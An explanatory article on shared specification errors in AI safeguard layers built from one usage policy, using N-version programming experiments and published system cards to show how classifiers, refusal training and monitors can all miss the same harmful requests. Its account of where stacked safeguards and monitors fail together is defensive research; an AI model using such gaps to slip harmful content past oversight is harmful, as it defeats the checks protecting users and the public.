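# Shared specification errors when AI safeguards are all written from one usage policy

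## How several AI safeguards come to rest on one policy

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually guard against misuse in several ways. They train the model to refuse some requests, run separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and add written rules. Each is a safeguard layer, a mechanism that can stop a harmful request or answer. Every layer needs a definition of harm, and a developer may take that definition from a single document, its usage policy. A fault in that policy, called a shared specification error, can then appear in every layer.

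Suppose a company runs an assistant for household chemistry, and its policy forbids help with making or concentrating forty named substances. Some months later, a new cleaning compound called velmarin goes on sale. It turns out to give off poisonous fumes when boiled down, but nobody adds it to the list. When a user asks how to boil down velmarin, the model answers, because its refusal training covered only the forty substances. The programs that screen requests and answers were trained on examples about the same forty, so they let the question and the reply through. An engineer who inspected the three layers would find that each was working as it was trained to.

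### The policy and the layers

A usage policy is a developer's written statement of what people may and may not use its AI system for. A current example is the *Usage Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It prohibits all users from activities ranging from weapons development to writing fake reviews, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses such as medical or legal advice, and gives guidelines for cases such as products that serve minors. Some sections also say what is still allowed. For instance, people may test the security of a computer system if its owner has authorized the work. A policy can leave out a harm or draw a line in the wrong place. Either mistake leaves a policy gap, which is a harmful case that the policy does not forbid.

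Developers know that their policies have gaps. Anthropic has committed to revising its usage policy as it learns of unanticipated risks, and it does so every year. Most of the changes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarify existing rules, with examples from misuse the company saw over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Others are new, including controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own.

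The list of forty substances is cruder than most real policies. Anthropic prohibits work on chemical weapons and their precursors without naming any chemical, and such wording can cover a substance its writers had never heard of. But people who label thousands of training examples need more definite guidance. They may label data and reach verdicts using a policy taxonomy, which is a list of content categories derived from the policy. The policy, the taxonomy and any other document that sets out what a component must do are all specifications. Velmarin could be left out at any of these stages, even if the policy's general wording covers it.

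Refusal training changes the model itself. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, a reward model learns from those judgments, and further training steers the main model toward answers that score well. In a variant, an AI system supplies some or all of the judgments, guided by principles that humans wrote. If the judgments favor refusing harmful requests, the model acquires a tendency to refuse them, which may extend to requests that no training example covered. A model that already knows a good deal of chemistry might refuse the velmarin question anyway.

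An input classifier is a program that checks a user's request for policy violations, such as asking for help with a forbidden substance. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models, working either from instructions or from extra training. Each looks for one type of violation, and the company can run several at once. When one flags a violation, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The labels on a classifier's training examples or the text of its instructions determine what it treats as a violation.

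An output classifier does the same for the model's answer. It can catch what an input classifier would probably miss, such as a dangerous recipe given in reply to a vague, innocent-looking question. The two classifiers process different text, so they can make different errors. But if their labels come from one taxonomy, they apply the same definition of which subjects are forbidden.

A written rule is an instruction or a pattern that someone writes by hand. It may be a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, or a text pattern that ordinary software looks for without using AI. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a rule layer of the second kind, which uses 174 text patterns to screen the actions an AI agent proposes to take on a computer. The paper covers dangerous commands and does not discuss usage policies. But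 a developer could also write such patterns from a policy, in which case there would be one for each of the forty substances and none for velmarin.

### Why layers look so strong on paper

Developers stack layers because each one alone is unreliable, and together they can let far fewer harmful requests through. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, the first lets through 100 out of 1,000. If the second misses a tenth of those, 10 remain, and if the third misses a tenth of the 10, one remains. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is then 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. Yang applies this calculation to two real layers, a rule layer that misses 13.4% of the actions it should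 block and an AI judge that misses 10.5%. Together they would miss about 1.4% if their errors were independent.

Everything hangs on that condition. For three layers A, B and C, the joint miss rate is always

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

The multiplication argument replaces the two conditional probabilities with the overall miss rates of B and C. This is valid only if the layers' misses are independent, and often they are not. The requests that get past a first classifier are not a representative sample of all harmful requests. They may be oddly worded or deal with obscure subjects, and a second classifier may miss them for the same reasons. With a policy gap, the conditional probability can reach 1.

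A small gap can do a lot of damage. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests concern velmarin, and every layer misses all 20. Each layer also misses 80 of the remaining 980, independently of the other layers. Each layer's miss rate is still exactly 10%, so testing the layers one at a time would not reveal any difference.

| Number of layers | Requests that pass all layers, if misses are independent | Requests that pass all layers, with 20 in a shared gap |
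|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | about 26.5 |
| 3 | 1 | about 20.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | about 20 |

With three layers, the joint miss rate is about 2%, roughly twenty times what multiplying the layers' individual miss rates would predict. Adding a fourth layer built from the same list barely lowers that rate.

### One specification, several programs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A spare computer running the same program protects an aircraft if a part breaks, but not if the program has a bug, because copying software also copies its faults, as Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance*. Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been working since 1975 on a remedy, which they came to call N-version programming. Several teams each write a program to do the same job from the same specification. The programs,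 called versions, run side by side, and a decision procedure looks for a result on which they agree. If one of three versions has a fault, the other two outvote it.

The method depends on keeping the teams apart. In Avizienis's process, the programming teams may not communicate with one another. A coordinating team hands out the specification, answers questions only in writing, and keeps the correspondence so that it can search for leaks if two versions turn out to have related faults. Avizienis also suggests giving the teams different programming languages, tools and algorithms. The founding conjecture was that independent work would make identical faults much rarer. Experiments have to establish how much rarer, and in a well-known 1986 test John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that the failures of separately written versions were not statistically independent. A coincident failure occurs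 when two or more versions, or two or more safeguard layers, fail on the same input, whatever the reason.

Even teams that work in isolation all have to read one document, the specification. Avizienis calls it the "hard core" of the approach and warns that inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions in it are likely to lead otherwise independent teams to related faults. If the specification for a landing program gave a safe height in feet where its author meant meters, three careful teams would write three programs that correctly implemented the wrong height. Because the programs would agree, the mistake would pass the vote.

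An error in carrying out a specification is different from an error in the specification itself. Suppose a user of the household assistant misspells one of the forty substances, and the input classifier fails to recognize it. The specification was right, but the classifier didn't follow it. Another layer has a fair chance of catching the mistake (the output classifier, for example, will probably read an answer with the correct spelling), and the engineers can improve the input classifier with more varied examples. In the velmarin case, the classifier passed the request because it followed a specification that was wrong. More training on the same labels would not help, because a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would still pass velmarin. Somebody has to notice the gap, change the document, and update each layer that depends on it.

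The analogy with N-version programming has limits. Three versions do the same job and settle disagreements by vote, so two wrong versions can outvote a right one. Safeguard layers do different jobs, and normally a single layer is enough to stop a request. A stack of safeguards therefore tolerates misses better than a vote does when different layers miss different requests, but a false alarm from any one layer can block a harmless user. The stack loses its advantage over a vote when all the layers share the same omission.

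### Dung and Mai on shared failures

Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to AI safety in general. They start from defense in depth, the practice of combining several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to a set of ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 0.1, ten times that of the single technique. Adding techniques therefore improves safety only to the extent that their failure modes differ. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with distinct failure modes to a more reliable one that shares its failure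 modes with the rest.

That much follows from probability theory, but there is less evidence on how far real techniques share failure modes. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Dung and Mai use argument and earlier research to judge which of seven alignment techniques are prone to which of seven failure modes. They judge that reinforcement learning from human feedback, its variant with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization (in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) share five of the seven. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory and uncertain.

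Dung and Mai also compare techniques, not policy documents. Their seven failure modes include deceptive models, collusion between AI systems and sudden jumps in capability, but not a mistake in the text that tells people what to train for. They also leave the monitoring of AI systems outside their scope. Still, a policy gap fits their definition of a failure mode well, because it is a condition under which quite dissimilar mechanisms may fail together. They worry most about failure modes that dissimilar techniques share.

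In practice, the layers may not inherit the policy's gaps. The household assistant was built so that they do, but a real model may refuse the velmarin request because its training covered the effects of poisonous fumes, whatever list its trainers used. If the layers do inherit the gaps, a second specification might help. Avizienis treats two or more distinct specifications, derived from the same user requirements, as the limiting case of diversity. For AI safeguards, the equivalent would be a separately authored specification, a second document on the same hazards written by people who do not use the first. They might include velmarin, or they might consult the same reference books as the first authors and leave it out again.

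## What shared and separate specifications did in software experiments

From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, researchers in the United States and Europe tested N-version programming in a series of experiments. In 2026, two groups tested it again with AI models as the programmers. Most of the experiments used a single specification, and a few used more than one. Together they provide fairly good evidence of how often programs written separately from the same specification fail in the same way. There is much less evidence on whether a second specification helps.

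### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 programs that students wrote at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California. Each program used simulated radar echoes to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checked fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether any three echoes in a row were too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results into 241 true-or-false outputs, the last of which was the launch decision. The students worked alone and emailed their questions, but they could use any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each student got a different set of cases so that the tests would not remove the same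 faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an oracle, another program whose outputs they treated as correct. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the oracle's. Because the oracle implemented the same requirements, an output that followed a mistake in those requirements would have counted as correct.

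Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that compares the experiment with its 2026 repetition. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed at once. The excess is about a hundred standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Shared teachers don't explain it either, since the common faults appeared in programs from both universities.

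Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but their programs compared numbers to six digits and went wrong in borderline cases. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between the points may be zero but forgot that it may also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. But the same mistake did not always cause failures on the same inputs. The four programs that compared cosines each failed between 71 and 206 times, yet more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

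Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. They had rewritten it to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment on the same problem. If they are right, people who work separately from a sound document still make many of the same mistakes, and fixing a faulty policy would not by itself stop safeguard layers from missing the same requests.

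*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults more fully. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, programs failed on the same inputs even though their errors looked quite different.

In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) describes how this can result from what he calls error masking. Most of the launch conditions are met if at least one group of points has some property. If a program misjudges one group, its answer is still right whenever another group has the property. The mistake shows only on inputs where no other group does, and those inputs are the same for every program. Two students' programs with unrelated mistakes in the same condition will therefore tend to fail together. Bishop's analysis allows for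 an effect of ten to a hundred times in this problem, and he thinks the problem may be close to a worst case. Some of the tenfold excess in the 1986 results may therefore be due to Knight and Leveson's choice of problem.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and several of his former students did not accept the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics held that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process rather than N-version programming. They objected that Knight and Leveson had imposed no development method on the students, that the acceptance test of 200 cases was too small, and that the specification was only six pages long. Avizienis conjectured that his own stricter procedure would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He pointed to a later study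 at his university in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. Some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know one another. The programs were also of reasonable quality, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting. Their main argument was that the six-language study had counted faults and never tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make versions fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not establish independence. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran that test on twenty programs written by a procedure close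 to the one Avizienis recommended. It also found that the failures were not independent.

The two sides also disagreed about specification length. The six-language study's specification was 64 pages long, which Avizienis took as a sign of a more serious problem with more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson objected that much of the document consisted of algorithms and intermediate values that every team had to reproduce, which left the teams less room to differ.

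Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, because both experiments that tested for it rejected it. But Avizienis had a point about strict procedure, which seems to reduce the number of shared faults even if the remaining failures are still correlated. Bishop counts eight similar faults in the 27 student programs and only two in the twelve programs of a 1993 flight-control experiment, which used a refined form of Avizienis's procedure. In the 1993 experiment, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing, and three versions voting failed about 13 times less often than one. A detailed specification leaves less room for misunderstanding, but it also passes its own errors on to every team more uniformly. A developer who turns a usage policy into a detailed labeling guide faces the same trade-off.

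### The same specification, given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents that write and correct code on their own. They gave the original specification word for word to 23 models running in five agent systems, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against a new oracle.

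| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures expected if versions fail independently | about 127 | about 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three versions voting, per million inputs | about 40 | 131 |

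Voting cut the students' average failures by a factor of about 17 but the agents' by only a factor of three, even though the agents' programs look more independent when measured by coincident failures. The two measures differ because a coincident failure counts once whether two versions fail or eighteen. To see which programs failed together, Ron and colleagues computed φ, the correlation between two versions' failures, for each pair. It is 1 if the two fail on exactly the same inputs and about 0 if they fail independently. For 121 pairs it was exactly 1. Their figures fit a block of about 18 versions that all fail on the same 419 inputs. Whenever at least two of three voters belong to that block, the vote is wrong on all 419.

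Voting did help. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three, but this overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all single-version failures and any two sound programs outvote it. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures.

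Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors stem from weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson printed the specification in full, so readers can check this conclusion, and it holds for only a small part of the failures. The most common fault is in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they do not. The specification clearly describes the test as whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle", and 27 of the 48 programs, including all eleven from OpenAI's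 Codex, got this right. The shared fault was therefore either a misreading of a clear sentence or a mistake in geometry.

The other fault that Ron and colleagues discuss comes from the specification itself. One condition tests whether an angle is smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, and the glossary lets programmers measure the angle in either direction. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires programs to compare numbers to six significant digits. Suppose that ε is 3. An angle of 0.141591 is smaller than the lower threshold, 0.141593, so the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the angle and the upper threshold are both 6.14159 to six digits, so the condition fails. A programmer could therefore follow the specification exactly and still write a program that disagrees with the oracle.

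This ambiguity about the angle accounts for only about ten of the 429 coincident failures among all 48 programs, and the wrong circle explains nearly all the rest. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, and coincident failures among them make up 419 of the total.

In the second 2026 study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems. These problems have precise statements and one correct behavior, so the specification is unlikely to explain many of the failures. The share of problems solved entirely correctly rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a majority vote of five, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model had written all the programs, that percentage fell below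 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. If the same holds for classifiers, a developer that builds them all from one model should expect overlapping misses even with a perfect policy.

### Two models of coincident failure

Knight and Leveson's result was less surprising in the light of a model that David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published in 1985. It starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, where the version is a random pick from all the programs that a development process might produce. On any one input, two separately written versions fail together with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

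P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of the multiplication argument. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So in any realistic case, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody has copied anything.

Suppose half the inputs have a difficulty of 0.01 and the other half 0.19. The average is 0.10, so two versions that failed independently would both fail on 0.01 of the inputs. Adding the variance, 0.0081, gives the true figure of 0.0181. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails is 18.1%.

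A specification error is the extreme case, in which θ(x) is 1 and every version that follows the document fails. Two layers of the household chemistry assistant both miss every velmarin request, so the formula gives 26.5 misses per 1,000 for the pair, the same as in the earlier table.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from two different development methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

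P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose method B reverses the difficulties in the example, so that inputs with a failure probability of 0.01 under A have 0.19 under B, and vice versa. A version from A and a version from B then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019, less than a fifth of the figure for independent failures.

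To help, a second specification would have to reduce the covariance between the layers' misses. If the household assistant's second layer followed a separately written specification that included velmarin but had an equally large gap elsewhere, each layer would still miss 10% of harmful requests, but both layers would miss about 9.7 per 1,000 instead of 26.5. If the two gaps coincided, nothing would improve. Only evidence about real documents can settle which outcome is more likely. Ron and colleagues observe that changing the agent, the model or the language did not amount to a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense, since the same inputs stayed hard.

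### How many shared faults came from the specification

A high θ(x) may reflect tricky geometry or a bad sentence in the specification, and telling which requires tracing the faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a report on the twenty-version experiment, gives the clearest count. System testing found 61 distinct faults. Seven of them appeared in similar form in several programs, the most widespread in as many as fourteen. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification. The specification evidently gave the programmers a lot of trouble, since according to Bishop, the teams in this NASA experiment sent in an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 per team in the 1993 flight-control experiment.

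The report also considers whether the teams could have found the faults by running the programs against each other and investigating every disagreement. Comparing them in pairs would have eliminated about 90% of the faults. Comparing five at a time could have detected four of the seven similar ones. The limits of the method follow from a formula in Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*. The chance that a test case reveals a failure is

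P(at least one version fails) × (1 − γ),

where γ is the chance that all the answers agree even though at least one version has failed. Take a fault that affects one input in 200. If the versions never agree on a wrong answer, about 600 random tests give a 95% chance of detecting it. If they agree 99% of the time, it takes about 60,000. If γ is 1, as when every program faithfully follows the same wrong instruction, no number of tests is enough.

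Ordinary testing also removes specification faults less readily than coding faults. Bishop cites an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program at KFK, the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe, Germany. Only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed more than 90% of the other faults but only two of the specification faults. In ten cases, two of the three versions shared a fault.

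The experiments differ in what share of the common faults came from the specification. Knight and Leveson attributed none of theirs to it, while in the twenty-version experiment both of the difficult common faults came from it. The difference probably has something to do with how much work had gone into each specification beforehand. Nobody has debugged a usage policy by having 27 people implement it, so the twenty-version result may be the better guide to AI safeguards.

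### Experiments with more than one specification

Kelly and Avizienis varied the specification in an experiment they published in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 versions from three documents: one in English, one in the formal language OBJ, and one in PDL, a notation for program designs. Knight and Leveson report 21 related faults in their paper but don't divide them by cause. Voting helped little, since on 100 test inputs a single version failed 27% of the time on average and three versions voting failed 20%. Knight and Leveson give these figures in their reply and add that the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

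The experiment is a weak test of separate specifications because one person wrote all three. Knight and Leveson called the independence "syntactic only". An author who has misunderstood the problem will repeat the misunderstanding in each notation. A new notation may still force an author to settle points that plain English leaves vague. Bishop reports that fairly formal notations did reduce faults caused by ambiguity and incompleteness, but this is a reason to write one specification well rather than to write several.

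In 1981, C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues came closer to real independence in work on process-control software. They had two specifications written independently in a formal language and used mathematical techniques to check that the two were consistent. This let them find and repair faults in the specifications before anyone had written a version of the program. It is the most direct evidence in the early literature that a second specification can expose errors in the first. Knight and Leveson, who describe the method, do not say how many errors it exposed. They do point out that the programs were later judged correct whenever their outputs agreed, so testing would not necessarily have caught an error that remained in both specifications.

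The best numbers come from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), which Bishop helped to run. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple nuclear reactor protection system, and the project used two specifications. When the teams ran the finished programs against each other, they found seven faults, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of the faults each affected only one version, because the programmers had interpreted the text differently. The other two each affected two versions.

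Every shared fault in PODS traced to the requirements, even with two specifications in use. Comparing the programs exposed these faults because at least one version was correct in each case. The second specification's contribution is less clear, because Bishop does not match the faults to the two documents, and three teams reading one vague text might have disagreed in the same way.

In a later study of the same programs, Bishop and his colleagues switched individual faults in early versions on and off to measure how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Most of the strongly correlated pairs came from known problems in the requirements. Other pairs had a strong negative correlation because one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong at once. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for such negative correlation,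 though here it arose by accident from the way the programs were built. The comparisons also revealed that the final programs, which the teams had believed to be perfect, shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

Bishop considers the effect of separate specifications on common faults uncertain, and he warns that two specifications may turn out to have different requirements. In practice, he writes, developers would use a single good specification method unless they could show that the two specifications were mathematically equivalent. A second usage policy could hardly meet that condition, and it would be of little use if it did, because it would have the same gaps as the first.

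### Planting errors in a specification

In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997), Voas and Kassab imitated specification errors on purpose rather than waiting for one to turn up, as experimenters usually have to. They took five student-written programs that control the lights at a road junction, and listed eleven instructions in the specification, such as when to give eastbound traffic a red light. For each test, they picked one instruction and changed the value that one program computed for it. They then shifted the corresponding value in the other four programs by the same amount, as if all five programmers had followed the same wrong line, and checked whether the majority vote changed.

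They planned 5,610 tests, pairing each of the eleven instructions with 510 inputs, and kept only the 69% in which a majority of the unaltered programs agreed on an output. The planted error changed the vote in 23% of those they kept. Errors in the instruction about the eastbound red light changed the most votes, 164. Voas and Kassab suggest this was because the instruction applied when several cars arrived at once, a situation that had confused some of the programming teams, and because the test inputs happened to exercise it more than the other instructions.

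The 23% measures how often an error shared by all the versions would have changed the outcome in this one small system. It doesn't measure how often specifications are wrong, because Voas and Kassab inserted every error themselves. Diversity didn't necessarily protect the other 77% either, since a shifted value may have made no difference to the lights for that input. The ranking of the instructions is more useful, because engineers can use it to decide which lines of the document to check most carefully. A developer could try something similar with a policy by changing one line, relabeling the training data to match, and counting how many final decisions change.

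The method does not extend easily to omissions. Voas and Kassab could shift a value only because each program already computed one, and they set incomplete specifications aside for that reason. The household assistant's policy does not mention velmarin, so there is no line to alter.

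## Tracing each safeguard back to the documents behind it

To find out which safeguards a faulty policy would affect, a developer has to know where each one's definition of harm came from. A derivation record shows this by listing every safeguard layer with the documents and data that shaped it, going back to the first document somebody wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their safeguards against biological and chemical weapons for an outsider to fill in much of this record.

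### How to draw the record

A complete chain has seven links. The first is a threat model, an account of who might use the system to cause harm and how. The next three are the usage policy, the policy taxonomy and a labeling guide, which explains how to assign an example to a category. People or AI systems follow the guide to produce the fifth link, the training data. The last two are the threshold, which is the score at which a classifier blocks something, and the test set, which is the cases on which the developer judges whether the layer works. Many layers lack one or two of these links; a handwritten rule, for instance, has no training data.

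The household chemistry assistant's three layers might each have their own training data, but they all trace back to the same list of forty substances. A mislabeled batch of examples for the input classifier would affect only that classifier, while the omission of velmarin from the list affects all three layers.

More generally, let A(L) be the set of all documents and data upstream of layer L. Two layers can inherit the same fault only from something that belongs to both sets:

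shared sources = A(L₁) ∩ A(L₂).

The record identifies faults that layers could inherit together. It can't rule out coincident failures like those in the software experiments, which can occur even when two layers have no source documents in common.

Each entry needs a version or date, since developers rarely update all their layers at once. It should also show whether someone has confirmed the link or only assumed it. If nobody knows whether two layers share a source, it is safer to assume they do until someone finds out.

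### One taxonomy behind GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes safeguards that clearly trace back to a common source. The threat model covers two routes to biological harm, in which the AI helps either novices or experts make and use known biological threats. OpenAI drew on it to write a taxonomy with three main categories. Weaponization help has hardly any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology is practical help that could serve either vaccine research or a weapon. Low-risk dual-use biology is general scientific explanation.

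OpenAI used this taxonomy in several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, practical help on dual-use subjects. It also built a two-part monitor. A fast topic classifier decides whether a conversation relates to biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides which category of the taxonomy, if any, an answer belongs to, and this determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI also used the taxonomy to pick out accounts for human review.

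Suppose the taxonomy left out some dangerous kind of biological help. The model would not have been specifically trained to refuse it. The answer would fit none of the reasoning monitor's categories, so the monitor would probably let it through, and the account screening would have nothing to flag. The topic classifier would still identify the subject as biology, because its definition is much broader than the taxonomy. But it can't block anything. It only selects which conversations go to the reasoning monitor, so it can't make up for the gap in the taxonomy, and any conversation it misses never reaches the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 96% of biology conversations.

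The human reviewers are a better safeguard against an omission. They include experts on biological threats, who could recognize a danger missing from the taxonomy, but only in accounts that come to their attention.

OpenAI does not say how it turned the taxonomy into training examples, what guidance the labelers had, or how it set the monitor's threshold. It did show its biological content policy to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, so someone with inside access could fill in parts of the record that the public can't. OpenAI also acknowledges that some risk remains from gray areas in the policy, where experts disagree about what to restrict.

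### Separate training in the 2026 cards

OpenAI keeps the model's safety training on biology prompts separate from the training of its classifiers in order to "decorrelate our safeguards", according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company repeats this statement in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026.

Separate training can keep a bad batch of labels in one layer from spreading to another. But the layers can still share a definition of harm if they are based on the same document, just as Avizienis's programming teams worked separately but all had the same specification. OpenAI is less clear about which documents it used. It trained Astra not to produce biological content that its "safety policies" disallow, while the reasoning monitor blocks answers that count as high-risk under "the threat taxonomy". These could be two texts with different authors, or the taxonomy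 could be a detailed version of the policies. With GPT-5, OpenAI used the taxonomy to train the model to follow the policies. OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws this in its account of the newer safeguards.

The layers differ in what they block. OpenAI uses the monitor to restrict some dual-use help that the model's training allows, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. It also gave Astra a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on in high-risk situations. But a developer can get these differences from one taxonomy by choosing different cutoffs, and no cutoff will catch a subject that the taxonomy has no category for.

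The safeguards also share an earlier source, the threat model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI largely kept the biological threat model from GPT-5 and used it to guide the development of the safeguards as a whole. Some of the model's safety training examples came from threat scenarios. By the time of Astra, the company was considering a wider range of actors, from lone individuals to state programs and autonomous AI agents. To prepare for still more capable models, it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. Involving more people makes an omission less likely, but training the layers separately won't remove one that remains, because both layers start from the same threat model.

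OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. These look for patterns in the model's internal activity that suggest it is about to write something harmful. When a classifier finds such a pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI retrains the classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models. It does not say which document defined the harmful examples used in training.

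With Astra, the company also began monitoring customers' AI agents for misalignment, such as moving sensitive data without authorization. This monitor compares an agent's actions with the user's intent, so it has a different source from the biological safeguards, but it also guards against a different hazard. If a user asks for dangerous help that the taxonomy omits, an agent that provides it is doing what the user intended, so this comparison would not flag it.

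The one chain that clearly starts outside OpenAI leads to a test using BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts maintained by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the flagship GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts. The same model scored 94.3% on OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts any safe answer as a success, while BioTIER measures refusals. SecureBio may also have a different standard for which requests a model should refuse. Still, the prompts on which the two organizations disagree are a good place to look for policy gaps.

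### Models that read the policy

OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that an ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples and has to infer the rule the labelers followed. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a policy and a piece of content together and reason about how the policy applies to the content. Developers can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI uses an internal tool of the same kind, called Safety Reasoner, in GPT-5's safeguards, and it describes the reasoning monitor in the 2026 cards as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

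In a derivation record, this kind of layer has a very short chain from policy to verdict. If the household assistant had one, adding velmarin to the policy could close that layer's gap the same day. Until then, the layer would have the same gap as the others. The chain has one other branch, because OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on labeling tasks, and it may have picked up the experts' habits.

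Version dates matter more when policies can be updated quickly. OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's policy in less time than it takes to retrain a classifier, and it often launches a model with strict policies that it adjusts later. One layer may then follow this month's policy while another still reflects last year's. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested the models on examples from 2022 and had to adapt one policy to account for later changes. Someone who saw two such layers disagree might mistake the outdated one for an independent one.

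A developer can also train the main model on the policy text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches reasoning models the text of human-written safety specifications and trains them to reason about it before answering. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* confirms that OpenAI's main reasoning models now learn its safety policies this way.

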